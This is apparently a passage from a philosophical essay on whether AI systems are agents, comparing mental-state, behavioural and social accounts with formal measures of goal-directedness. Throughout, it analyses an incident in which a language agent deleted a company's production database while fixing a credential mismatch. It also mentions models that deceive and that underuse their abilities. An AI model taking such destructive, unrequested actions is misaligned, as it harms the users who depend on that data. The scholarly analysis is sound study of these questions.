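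The running instance also seems to me the best candidate when we explain actions. The PocketOS agent guessed that its command would affect only staging. Claude Opus 4.6 had learned in training that "staging" means a test environment, and every instance of the model could draw on this. But the idea that this particular volume belonged to staging existed only in that session, as did the aim of getting rid of the credential mismatch. The standard theory needs the belief and the desire to come together in one agent and cause the action. If they existed at all, they came together in the instance. The model had no view about PocketOS, and other instances of it were answering unrelated questions while this one deleted the database.

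Someone who attributes the beliefs to a character will say that they belonged to the helpful engineer the instance was playing. Similarly, an actor who plays a poisoner doesn't want anyone dead. But if the glass holds real poison, we explain the death by what the actor or the props manager knew and wanted, and there may be no one comparable behind the helpful engineer. If Andreas is right that the representation of the character's goals helps to cause the output, then that representation helped to send the command to Railway, and a causal theorist has little reason to care whether we call the goals the character's or the instance's. If something else drove the output, the character's goals don't explain the deletion. Someone with a saved copy of the session could get some evidence about which is true by telling the agent, just before the command, that it can stop role-playing, and seeing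 whether it still deletes the volume.

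## Can agency be defined without mental states?

If a system is an agent only when beliefs and desires cause what it does, most users, courts and regulators have to guess whether they are dealing with one, because few of them can stop a language agent just before a command and question a saved copy. Some philosophers and social scientists see this as a fault in the definition. They have tried to define agency by a system's behaviour, by how an observer describes it, or by how people treat it.

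### The case against mental-state definitions

The philosopher Kenneth Himma gave a typical mental-state definition, which Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, quote and reject. On his definition, X is an agent if and only if X can have intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, that directly cause a performance. Critics of such definitions make three claims of very different strength, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates:

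- Some agents have no mental representations.
- We can explain much skilled human action without mental representations.
- We can explain all action without them.

The usual example of an agent without representations is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues count bacteria as minimal agents, and hardly anyone thinks a bacterium has beliefs about sugar. Animals are harder to judge. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a basic mechanism that need not represent anything, sometimes explains behaviour as well as a desire does. Davidson thought only creatures with language have beliefs, which would mean that a dog digging up a bone isn't acting intentionally.

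If the standard theory is supposed to cover every kind of agency, a single example of a bacterium acting would refute it. Most defenders can avoid this by saying that the theory covers only intentional agency and that simpler kinds exist. That seems reasonable, but a bacterium does nothing intentionally, so anyone who accepts that bacteria act has to give up the standard conception's claim that all action derives from intentional action.

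Some philosophers argue that skilled activities like driving, improvising jazz or chatting don't require mental representations. Hubert Dreyfus thought that people do these things by responding directly to the situation, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that coped with a changing environment without symbolic reasoning. Explaining every small turn of a steering wheel by its own belief and desire would require an implausible number of very specific representations. There is also no generally accepted theory of what a mental representation is.

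Defenders reply that the theory never required the driver to think consciously about the wheel. Her movements can come from motor schemata, stored patterns of movement that run automatically to serve a goal, and she is usually driving somewhere she intends to go. This reply works better for a trip to the office than for catching a cup as it falls off a table, where the movement serves no earlier plan. But even if the theory doesn't cover some skilled actions, it still covers the trip, so these exceptions only limit its scope. A language model that writes a sentence word by word may be like a fluent speaker in that neither needs a separate intention for each word, though the speaker usually has something she wants to say.

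Only the claim that we can explain all action without representations would refute the standard theory, and that claim has the least support. Those who defend it, such as Anthony Chemero, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, mostly extend the argument about skill and expect similar explanations to eventually cover all other action. But someone who books a flight in March for a wedding in August is not responding to anything around her. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call such cases "representation-hungry", and it's hard to see how anyone could explain them without an inner state that stands for the wedding.

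Ranisch and Salloch (2026) report in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* that some critics fault the standard definition for referring to mental states rather than observable, agent-like behaviour, especially when the system isn't alive. They also cite Elena Popa, who ties an artefact's agency to human goals. We assume that other people have beliefs partly because they are built like us, and this reasoning extends to some extent to dogs. A program is not built like us, and its fluent talk about what it wants is weak evidence that it wants anything, because it learned to talk from people who want things.

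The complaint that nobody can ever confirm a machine's inner states is about what we can know, so it can't show that a definition based on those states is wrong. Whether a killing was murder depends on what the killer intended, and courts keep that requirement even though intention is often hard to establish. The complaint is also too strong, since researchers can alter a network's activations and see whether its output changes. Still, a hospital that has to decide this year how closely to supervise an agent can't wait for that research, and it may reasonably want a concept it can apply to what it sees.

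### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett attributed beliefs and desires to systems without requiring that each one correspond to something inside the system. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you work from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will protect its queen even though she can't calculate what its circuits will do.

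Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance as an intentional system by definition (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). On this view, there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. If a user can reliably predict what a language agent will do by asking what would get the job done, the agent has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question about whether they are real.

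The obvious worry is that this account counts far too many things as agents. We could say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is at 18. We could even say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the universe and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that we learn nothing new about the lectern by describing it this way. But he put the thermostat at the bottom of a continuum that runs up to us. Its "beliefs" are barely about temperature, since the same device could control the water level in a tank if connected to a float. If we gave it more senses and more to do, so that it could tell who is at home, check fuel prices and order more oil, its inner workings would fit fewer and fewer other situations, and it would become more natural to say that its states are about heating a house. Dennett thought that there was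 no point in this series at which real belief begins.

Another worry is that agency becomes a matter of opinion if it depends on how people find it useful to describe things. Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) answers that some patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every bit. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes a million bits to list but only a few words to describe. If a random 1% of the digits are wrong, stating the rule and listing the exceptions still takes only about 81,000 bits. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are part of a short description of what somebody does, and that description can be good even though it makes mistakes.

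He also imagined Martians who could predict the position of every particle on Earth. They would foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she placed an order, but they'd miss that many different movements would have placed the same order. Likewise, someone who worked through all the arithmetic inside the PocketOS agent could have predicted its command letter by letter without noticing that a differently worded command would have deleted the same volume. The intentional description captures what these commands have in common.

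The difficulty is that two descriptions can be equally good. One may be simpler and the other more accurate, and Dennett accepted that there would then be no fact about which of them was right. GPT-4o's habit of choosing option A may be such a case. If indifference and a weak preference would account for it equally well, Dennett would see nothing left to discover. Most defenders of the standard theory won't accept this, because they want to know which state caused the choice. (Several researchers have since turned the intentional stance into numerical measures of goal-directedness.)

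### Floridi and Sanders on levels of abstraction

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further than Dennett by defining agents without mentioning beliefs or desires. Their definition depends on a level of abstraction, which is a choice of which features of a system to observe. In Floridi's example of wine, a taster looks at one set of features and a buyer looks at another, such as the maker, vintage and price, and neither description is more correct. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends these levels as levels of knowledge.

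At a given level of abstraction, a system is an agent if it satisfies three criteria. We can write its rule of behaviour as s′ = f(s, i), where s is its present state, i is the input from outside and s′ is its next state.

- Interactivity means that the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state, so s′ depends on i.
- Autonomy means that it can change its state without a stimulus, so s′ can differ from s even when there is no input.
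- Adaptability means that it can change the rules by which its state changes, so f itself changes.

The table applies these criteria to three familiar kinds of system.

| System | Interactivity | Autonomy | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, it responds to the temperature | Only if it has something like a timer | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, it replies to moves | Yes, if it goes on searching during the opponent's turn | Only if it learns from its games |
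| Language agent | Yes, it responds to messages and errors | Yes, it can carry on for many steps without a new message | Yes for a user who sees it change its ways, no for an engineer who sees a fixed model |

Whether the language agent counts as adaptable depends entirely on the level at which it is described. Suppose a user tells the agent never to delete anything without asking. The agent saves this as a note and, a week later, asks before deleting a folder. To the user, it has learned a new rule. An engineer sees that the model's weights haven't changed and that the note is just more text for the model to process, so s has changed but f has not.

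We can describe any system that learns as following a fixed rule. If θ stands for whatever changes when the system learns, we can count θ as part of the state and write a single rule that updates θ together with s, the rest of the state. In 1961 Donald Michie built a machine out of about 300 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves, and Michie added or removed beads depending on how the game ended. An opponent who saw only the moves would say that the machine changed its strategy, while someone who watched the boxes would see one unchanging rule for moving beads. Perhaps a sufficiently detailed description of a person's brain would also show a fixed rule.

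Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, and they think one's purpose determines which level to use. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't settle disputes between people with different purposes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method for the opposite purpose, to bring out the differences between humans and computers. It examines, for instance, whether a designer can stop being responsible for a program that rewrites itself. The designer might prefer a level that hides the program's code, while someone the program has harmed might prefer one that shows it.

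van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), objects that the account is far too broad. Floridi and Sanders begin with a general definition on which an agent is a system that starts a change in its environment, and they admit that on this definition "there is no difference between Jan", a human being, "and an earthquake". The objection is fair to that definition, but the three criteria are stricter, since an earthquake doesn't alter its own rules. A related complaint is harder to answer. Philosophers usually mean by an agent something that things can be "up to", and the criteria don't capture this. van Lier describes laboratories in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them on a robot, all within narrow limits that people have set. One could say that the system decides what to try next, or that it only automates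 a larger part of the scientists' routine. It could meet all three criteria on either description.

Deborah Johnson made a similar objection in 2006, though she was writing about moral agency. She thought that computer systems satisfy four of the five conditions in the traditional account of action but fail the crucial one because they have no mental states. Even if we called some of their states mental, she argued, they would still lack intendings to act, which arise from an agent's freedom. But she thought computers have a kind of intentionality that rocks and other natural objects lack, because people make and deploy computers for a purpose.

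Floridi and Sanders can reply that Johnson assumes the requirement they reject. Her remark about purpose is a bigger problem for them, because a system can change state without a stimulus and still be carrying out someone else's plan, as an alarm clock does. But an employee also carries out other people's plans, so the fact that someone set the clock can't by itself explain why it lacks agency.

### Acting without intelligence

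In 2023 Floridi applied his view to language models, writing that in creating systems like ChatGPT we have "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". In his view, these systems are a new kind of agent rather than a new kind of mind, because they produce text that serves its purpose without understanding it.

van Lier replies that ChatGPT doesn't write meaningful text by itself. Somebody has to find the right prompt, check the result and correct it, and she needs to understand the text to do so. The agent that produces the finished text is therefore a team made up of the model and its user, and the team is not free of intelligence. This borrows from Sven Nyholm, who had argued that self-driving cars and automated weapons exercise agency only as junior partners of the people who supervise them.

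That was a good description of how many people used chatbots in 2023, but it fits language agents less well. In the PocketOS case, on Crane's account, the user's intelligence went into the original task but not into choosing the command that deleted the database. List similarly suggests that systems that wait for instructions may be like hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant much of the time but real while they are active.

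There is more reason to doubt that the models lack intelligence. Floridi assumes that they understand nothing, but this is partly an empirical question. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. Such units would be surprising in a system that understood nothing, although encoding locations isn't the same as understanding geography. If the models understand some of what they write, they may still be agents in Floridi's sense, but they aren't an example of agency without intelligence.

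### Agency in conversation

Symons and Abumusab also want to call chatbots agents without attributing intentions or representations to them. They object to what they call threshold accounts, which look for a single set of conditions that separates agents from everything else. They think such accounts make practical questions harder to answer. After a crash involving a Tesla on autopilot, for example, investigators need to separate what the car's software decided from what the driver decided before they can divide the blame between the driver and the developers. An anti-lock braking system adjusts the brakes faster than any driver could notice, so we can't hold the driver responsible for the individual adjustments. Symons and Abumusab think these distinctions are harder to draw if only humans can count as agents.

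We may not need to decide whether a machine is an agent to distinguish what it does from what a person does. Air crash investigators routinely distinguish the autopilot's outputs from the pilot's decisions without settling whether the autopilot is an agent.

For chatbots, they adapt three conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency. An agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, be a source of activity, and regulate that activity by some norm. They compare a cloud, whose motion depends entirely on physical conditions, with a gliding bird, which makes small movements to change its path. A chatbot has to meet the conditions in social surroundings. It counts as distinguishable because a conversation needs separate parties, and as a source of activity because it adjusts its replies and steers the conversation. It also follows norms, such as the 23 rules built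 into the chatbot Sparrow.

Symons and Abumusab defend the common-sense view that people have some sort of conversation with chatbots. They say that the objection that only agents can converse begs the question. But their own argument depends just as heavily on what counts as a conversation. A recorded telephone menu also takes turns, responds to what callers say and follows rules, and if that's enough for a conversation, then taking part in one is very little evidence of agency. Their use of Barandiaran's account is also contestable, because on the Stanford Encyclopedia's interpretation it requires an agent to maintain itself through metabolism, which no chatbot does.

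The case for social agency is stronger when it concerns a system's social consequences. Symons and Abumusab describe CarynAI, a chatbot version of the influencer Caryn Marjorie, which charged a dollar a minute and had about 1,000 customers in May 2023. Such a system could change what people expect of a partner even if it had no intentions. That makes it worth studying as a participant in social life, but we don't call gossip columns or dating apps agents, even though they have also changed what people expect of partners.

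### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), think that Symons and Abumusab do not go far enough, because they still treat agency as something an individual has, an idea Timaite and Castelle call incoherent. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they hold that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes give to things, and that it can vary with the observer and the setting. In one experiment they cite, some people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. On their view, there is no fact about which group was right, and it makes no sense to say that a model's agency is increasing.

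Timaite and Castelle base their account on two dimensions, flexibility and accountability, from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to do what one does, and having an obligation to do it. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research with this list. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included anticipation or any form of accountability, in his case obligation.

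They suggest questions to test whether people really treat a system as accountable. Would you blame it for a failure, given that it doesn't learn from being blamed? Would you give it a present and expect one back? They also warn of "agency washing", in which a company encourages the public to see its product as an agent so that the product gets blamed for a failure. The PocketOS case shows how easily this can happen without anyone planning it. Crane asked the agent for an explanation, much as he might have asked an employee, and many of the headlines were about what the agent did.

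This account plausibly explains how people come to treat something as an agent, but it has problems as an account of what agency is. People usually blame someone because they think she did something, so accountability seems to depend on an earlier judgment about who acted. A castaway who builds a raft is acting even though nobody is there to hold him to account. Timaite and Castelle could answer that he learned to act among people who did hold him to account. But whatever he retains from that learning once he is alone is a property of an individual.

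The account also makes it hard to see how a whole community could be wrong about what counts as an agent. European courts in the Middle Ages tried pigs for killing children, and the pigs were, for legal purposes, accountable. It would be strange to conclude that a pig gained the capacity to act when the court summoned it. Timaite and Castelle do seem to think that some attributions are mistaken. They criticise researchers who report that language models deceive people, arguing that the experimenters told the model what it wanted to achieve and so treated it as an agent from the start. But their own theory implies that the models are agents for those researchers.

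### When behaviour misleads

Relying on what people see is a problem because they see purposes very easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a box with an opening. Of the 34 students who were asked only what happened, all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another. Nobody would say that the triangles were agents. The film shows that an impression of agency is poor evidence of it, though it doesn't quite refute Dennett, because the intentional stance stops working as soon as one tries to predict what the triangles will do after the film ends. A chatbot trained on human conversation gives a far stronger impression of agency than a triangle can. Symons and Abumusab, who are otherwise friendly to artificial agents, warn that companies will exploit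 such impressions, and they doubt that the folk psychology behind the intentional stance will be much help in detecting the exploitation.

Ned Block's lookup-table machine, described in 1981, poses a problem for theories that define agency by behaviour alone. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with what the two parties have said so far, picks one and prints its next line. Its answers would be as good as the programmers could make them, so it would keep passing behavioural tests, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. If he's right, outward behaviour can't guarantee that a system thinks. Yet if a theory based on behaviour alone counts a person having the same conversation as an agent, it has to count the machine as one too.

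Nobody could build Block's machine, which has a stored reply for everything that users might say. Suppose that only ten words would make sense at each point in a conversation. A conversation of 100 words, which takes less than a minute, could then go in 10^100 ways, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block knew this kind of machine was impossible in practice, but that didn't matter to him because he was asking what intelligence is. It matters a great deal when we use behaviour as evidence of how a real machine works. A language model fits on ordinary storage, so it can't have a stored reply for everything, and when it copes well with a long and unusual task, it must be working out the answer by some more general method. We can therefore learn something about the inside of a real machine from its behaviour, but not whether the general method involves beliefs and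 desires.

### Do algorithms leave room for agency?

Christian List considers a critic who accepts that it's useful to talk as if AI systems were agents but insists that they are just mechanisms whose algorithms leave no room for intentional agency. He answers that we can describe the same system at several levels. Describing a person as a collection of neurons exchanging electrochemical signals is right for some medical purposes, but nobody would use that description to explain why she votes as she does or keeps a promise. The description in terms of neurons doesn't make the one in terms of reasons false, and the same goes for an AI system's algorithm and a description of what the system is trying to do.

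This seems right, and it defeats the critic's argument, since otherwise neurons would rule out human agency too. But it doesn't show that any machine is an agent. A word processor also has higher-level descriptions, in terms of documents and menus, and none of them involves goals.

List turns to the intentional stance for positive evidence of agency. Dennett sometimes treated success with the stance as what agency consists in, but List treats it only as evidence, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive. Such evidence can mislead, so List isn't committed to calling Block's machine an agent.

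List's account concerns free will, which he takes to require intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control over one's actions. He suggests that we shouldn't attribute free will to a system unless treating the system as a choice-making agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives. He wants to exclude thermostats and chess computers. A thermostat fails the test because a mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler. List points out that we could describe a chess computer as a deterministic system with a rule that takes each position to the next one, without mentioning choices or goals.

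The chess example is less convincing. There are around 10^44 legal chess positions, so a rule that listed the next move for each would be another of Block's tables. To state the rule briefly, we have to say that the machine picks the move with the highest value, and List concedes in a footnote that this might not eliminate the choice-making description. Perhaps a chess computer is a very narrow agent after all, or perhaps a short description that mentions maximising doesn't yet describe something with desires. If the latter is true, the same doubt will apply to more complex systems.

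List says that if an AI system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are infeasible in practice, we could say of it what we say of people. Complexity alone can't be enough, since the weather is also too complex to explain molecule by molecule, and attributing desires to a storm teaches us nothing about it. The intentional explanation must also help us understand the system. One may object that a language model would then count as an agent only because we understand it badly. List can reply that if engineers one day explained every output without mentioning goals, they would have removed some evidence for its agency without settling whether it had been an agent all along.

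List's condition of control is the closest he comes to the standard theory's requirement that mental states cause actions. Suppose someone on a committee raises her arm to vote yes. Her intention is what List calls a difference-making cause if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would still have raised her arm in similar circumstances where she had the same intention. A particular pattern of firing neurons usually fails this test, because her arm would also have gone up with a slightly different pattern.

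An engineer could apply both parts of this test to the PocketOS agent. Repeating the session without the credential mismatch, as in Löhrer and Sehon's test, would address only the first part. For the second, the engineer would have to keep the mismatch and vary small details, such as the wording of the error message, over many runs. If the agent deleted the volume in nearly all of them, its aim of fixing the mismatch would explain the deletion well. If it did so in only one run out of fifty, the aim might explain why it did something about the mismatch, but the deletion would probably be due more to the wording.

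## Can goal-directedness be measured?

An engineer who repeated the PocketOS session fifty times could count the deletions, but would still have to judge whether there were enough to show a goal. Several groups of researchers have tried to replace that judgment with a calculation of goal-directedness, the tendency to bring about certain states across varied circumstances and despite disturbance. Goal-directedness is less demanding than intentional action, since a heat-seeking missile is goal-directed and few people think it does anything on purpose. But on most accounts, a system with no goal-directedness would be a poor candidate for an agent.

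### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a statistical test. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that leads straight from input to output, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. If the observer starts out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

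P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / ( M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x) )

Here x is the sequence of inputs and y is the sequence of outputs. M_g(y | x) is the probability that an agent would produce those outputs, averaged over all the goals it might have:

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x)

where u is a possible goal, w_u is how likely that goal was before any evidence came in, and π_u(y | x) is the probability of the outputs if the system pursues u. M_d(y | x) is the same kind of average over device rules.

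Suppose four balloons lie in four different directions, and a robot takes three steps towards the red one. A device would take each of these steps with probability 0.25, and an agent that wanted the red balloon would take each with probability 0.9. A device would therefore take all three steps with probability 0.25³, or about 0.016. An agent would take them with probability ¼ × 0.9³, or about 0.182, because the red balloon was only one of four equally likely goals. This ignores the tiny chance that an agent seeking another balloon took the same steps by mistake. If the robot was equally likely to be a device or an agent before it moved, the probability that it is an agent is now 0.182 / (0.182 + 0.016), or about 0.92. The observer would have learned nothing from a single step, since an agent with an unknown goal is as likely as a device to set off in any of the four directions.

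Orseau and colleagues ran the test on a triangle moving around a simulated maze with four coloured balloons. Their device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allowed about 10^14 rules. The table gives the negative log of the probability that each explanation assigned to the path, so a lower number is better. Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better explanation by about 2.7.

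| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
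| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The clumsy route still counts as an agent's behavior because the balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would hardly ever have got there. The change of balloon counts as an agent's behavior only because Orseau and colleagues included agents that switch goals. Without them, the agent figure was 92.14, and the method would have favored the device explanation. So the result depends partly on which kinds of agent the observer includes.

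Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how the observer weighs simple explanations against complicated ones. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo counts as an agent, although it only reacts to the current position, because "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers that defines the network.

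In an ideal version of the test, the observer would consider every possible computer program and give a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). But a device program can contain a goal and a general-purpose planner, so describing any agent as a device adds only the planner's fixed length. The evidence for agency could never exceed that amount, however long the observer watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Nearly everything might then look like an agent, so they suggest a handicap for agents, such as giving goals a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). The handicap is sensible engineering, but if researchers choose it because it gives plausible verdicts, those verdicts are not independent evidence about which things are agents.

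### Would it have acted differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a test like Orseau's looks only at what a system actually does. Such a test could count a rock as an agent if it happened to be the right size to block a pipe, though nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop the water. They ask instead what the system would have done if its actions had affected the world differently. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

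Their main example is a mouse in the middle square of a row of three. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

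Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese, so that q = 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse seeking cheese will switch to choosing left. If the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that p = 0.25, the mouse should also choose left, because it will probably slide right. Kenton and colleagues count the mouse as an agent because its policy, its rule for choosing in each situation, depends on what its choices lead to.

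The same method can distinguish ends from means. The experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adjusts, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. In principle, a researcher could do this for every variable in a system and map which parts make decisions and what they are for.

A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process adapts to what actions lead to, but the policy is fixed once training ends. A trained Go network would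 keep playing to surround territory even if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won. It is therefore not an agent by this test, though it counts as one by Orseau's test.

Language agents are harder to classify, because their weights are fixed but they can still be given new information. An engineer with a saved copy of the PocketOS session could add a warning to the cloud provider's documentation that the volume also held the live bookings. If the agent then looked for another way to fix the mismatch, it would have adapted to a change in its action's effects without retraining. That would also support its statement that it had guessed the command would affect only the test environment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts an informal version of the definition, which requires a system to adapt if it is "aware" that its decisions have different effects,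 and calls this functional agency. It treats the definition as functional rather than phenomenal, so a system could meet it without having any experience.

Kenton and colleagues also use the test to correct a claim about the safety of recommender systems. Some researchers had proposed training such a system to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, hoping that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers fitted the model to past clicks, its predictions reflect how people's opinions shift when they see certain content. If their opinions had shifted differently, the recommender would have learned to show them different content. By this test, it is influencing their opinions in a goal-directed way, even though nobody gave it that goal.

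### A score instead of a verdict

The test in *Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents, while many people would like to know how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The idea is that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it has the goal helps to predict what it does. For a policy π and a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, the score is

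MEG_U(π) = max_π* E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system observes when making it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options available. E_π is the average over the situations and choices that arise when the system follows its actual policy, π. The comparison policies π* are as random as possible for a given level of success at U, and the formula uses the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues include every level of success because an incompetent agent can still have a goal. The last term subtracts the accuracy of guessing at random.

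For a single decision, the comparison policies have the form

π*(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is the situation, d is an option, the sum runs over all options d′, and E[U | d, s] is the utility one can expect from d. The number β sets how reliably the policy picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best.

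For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Choosing at random would give log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

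A mouse that always went away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since such consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, and no system can score above zero for an outcome that it can't affect. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. Twenty perfect choices like the mouse's would score 13.9, so it makes little sense to compare one system's score in a small maze with another's in a long office task.

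If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the simulated agent towards it. Both scores fell as the agent moved at random more often. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. The score for the official goal fell even though the agent always played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would have done if those squares had been its only goal.

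MEG does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, it must score at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. This helps safety testers, who can find signs of a plan for next week by measuring the system's score for tomorrow's state. But a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show that the system seeks that state as an end.

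The score also depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. Any system that never varies its choices gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly those choices, which is why MacDermott and colleagues think computing a language model's score for the text it writes would not be very informative. A low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right goal. MacDermott and colleagues also admit that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the environment, and they suggest that interventions like Kenton's might help. For example, if a robot has always found its charger by the window, "it wants the charger" and "it wants the window" predict its past movements equally well, so someone would have to move the charger to tell which is right.

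### Tests on language models

A chatbot may do badly at a task because it wasn't trying or because it couldn't do better. Tom Everitt and several colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). According to Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), the team first estimates what a model can do in controlled settings, then computes the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and finally looks at how much of its ability the model uses.

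Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from a few blocks, using a ruler that gives a slightly different reading each time. When asked only to measure a block, it takes ten readings and averages them. When building the tower, it measures each block once and picks some of the wrong ones. If careful measurement would have given it a tower of 100 centimetres, random picking gives 60 on average, and it builds one of 80, it has used about half of its ability.

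The real tasks required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not use their abilities fully. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and distinct from its performance, and prompts urging it to try harder made only a moderate difference. The measured levels are a poor guide to systems on sale in late 2026, but the distinction between being able to do a task and trying to do it still applies to them.

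It is less certain that the shortfall measures a lack of effort. Planning a tower while keeping track of ten readings for every block takes an ability that measuring one block does not. If a model lacks that ability, a test that checks the parts separately will count a failure of memory as a lack of effort. The test also assumes a goal that somebody has given the model, so a model pursuing some other goal would get a low score. The PocketOS agent, which kept working on the credential mismatch until it had deleted a database, might well get a high score.

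Other researchers have looked for goals inside networks. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the activations of models that had learned from sparse or dense feedback, and counted the sparse-feedback models as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this can work in general, because different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

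Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, but their experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim. They admit that the classifier may have been at fault. They also gave it only the raw weights, with no information about how the networks processed any input. Activations are probably a better place to look. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, probes applied to activations partly predicted the preferences of large language models.

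### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard's main claim is that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their counterexamples to MEG are easy to answer. They imagine a mouse that will fall into the same black hole whichever way it turns. Assuming that the mouse wants to reach the hole doesn't help us predict which way it will turn, so its score is zero. They rightly say of a similar case that a score of zero doesn't show that a mouse has no such goal. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score only as evidence, and the mouse's movements provide none.

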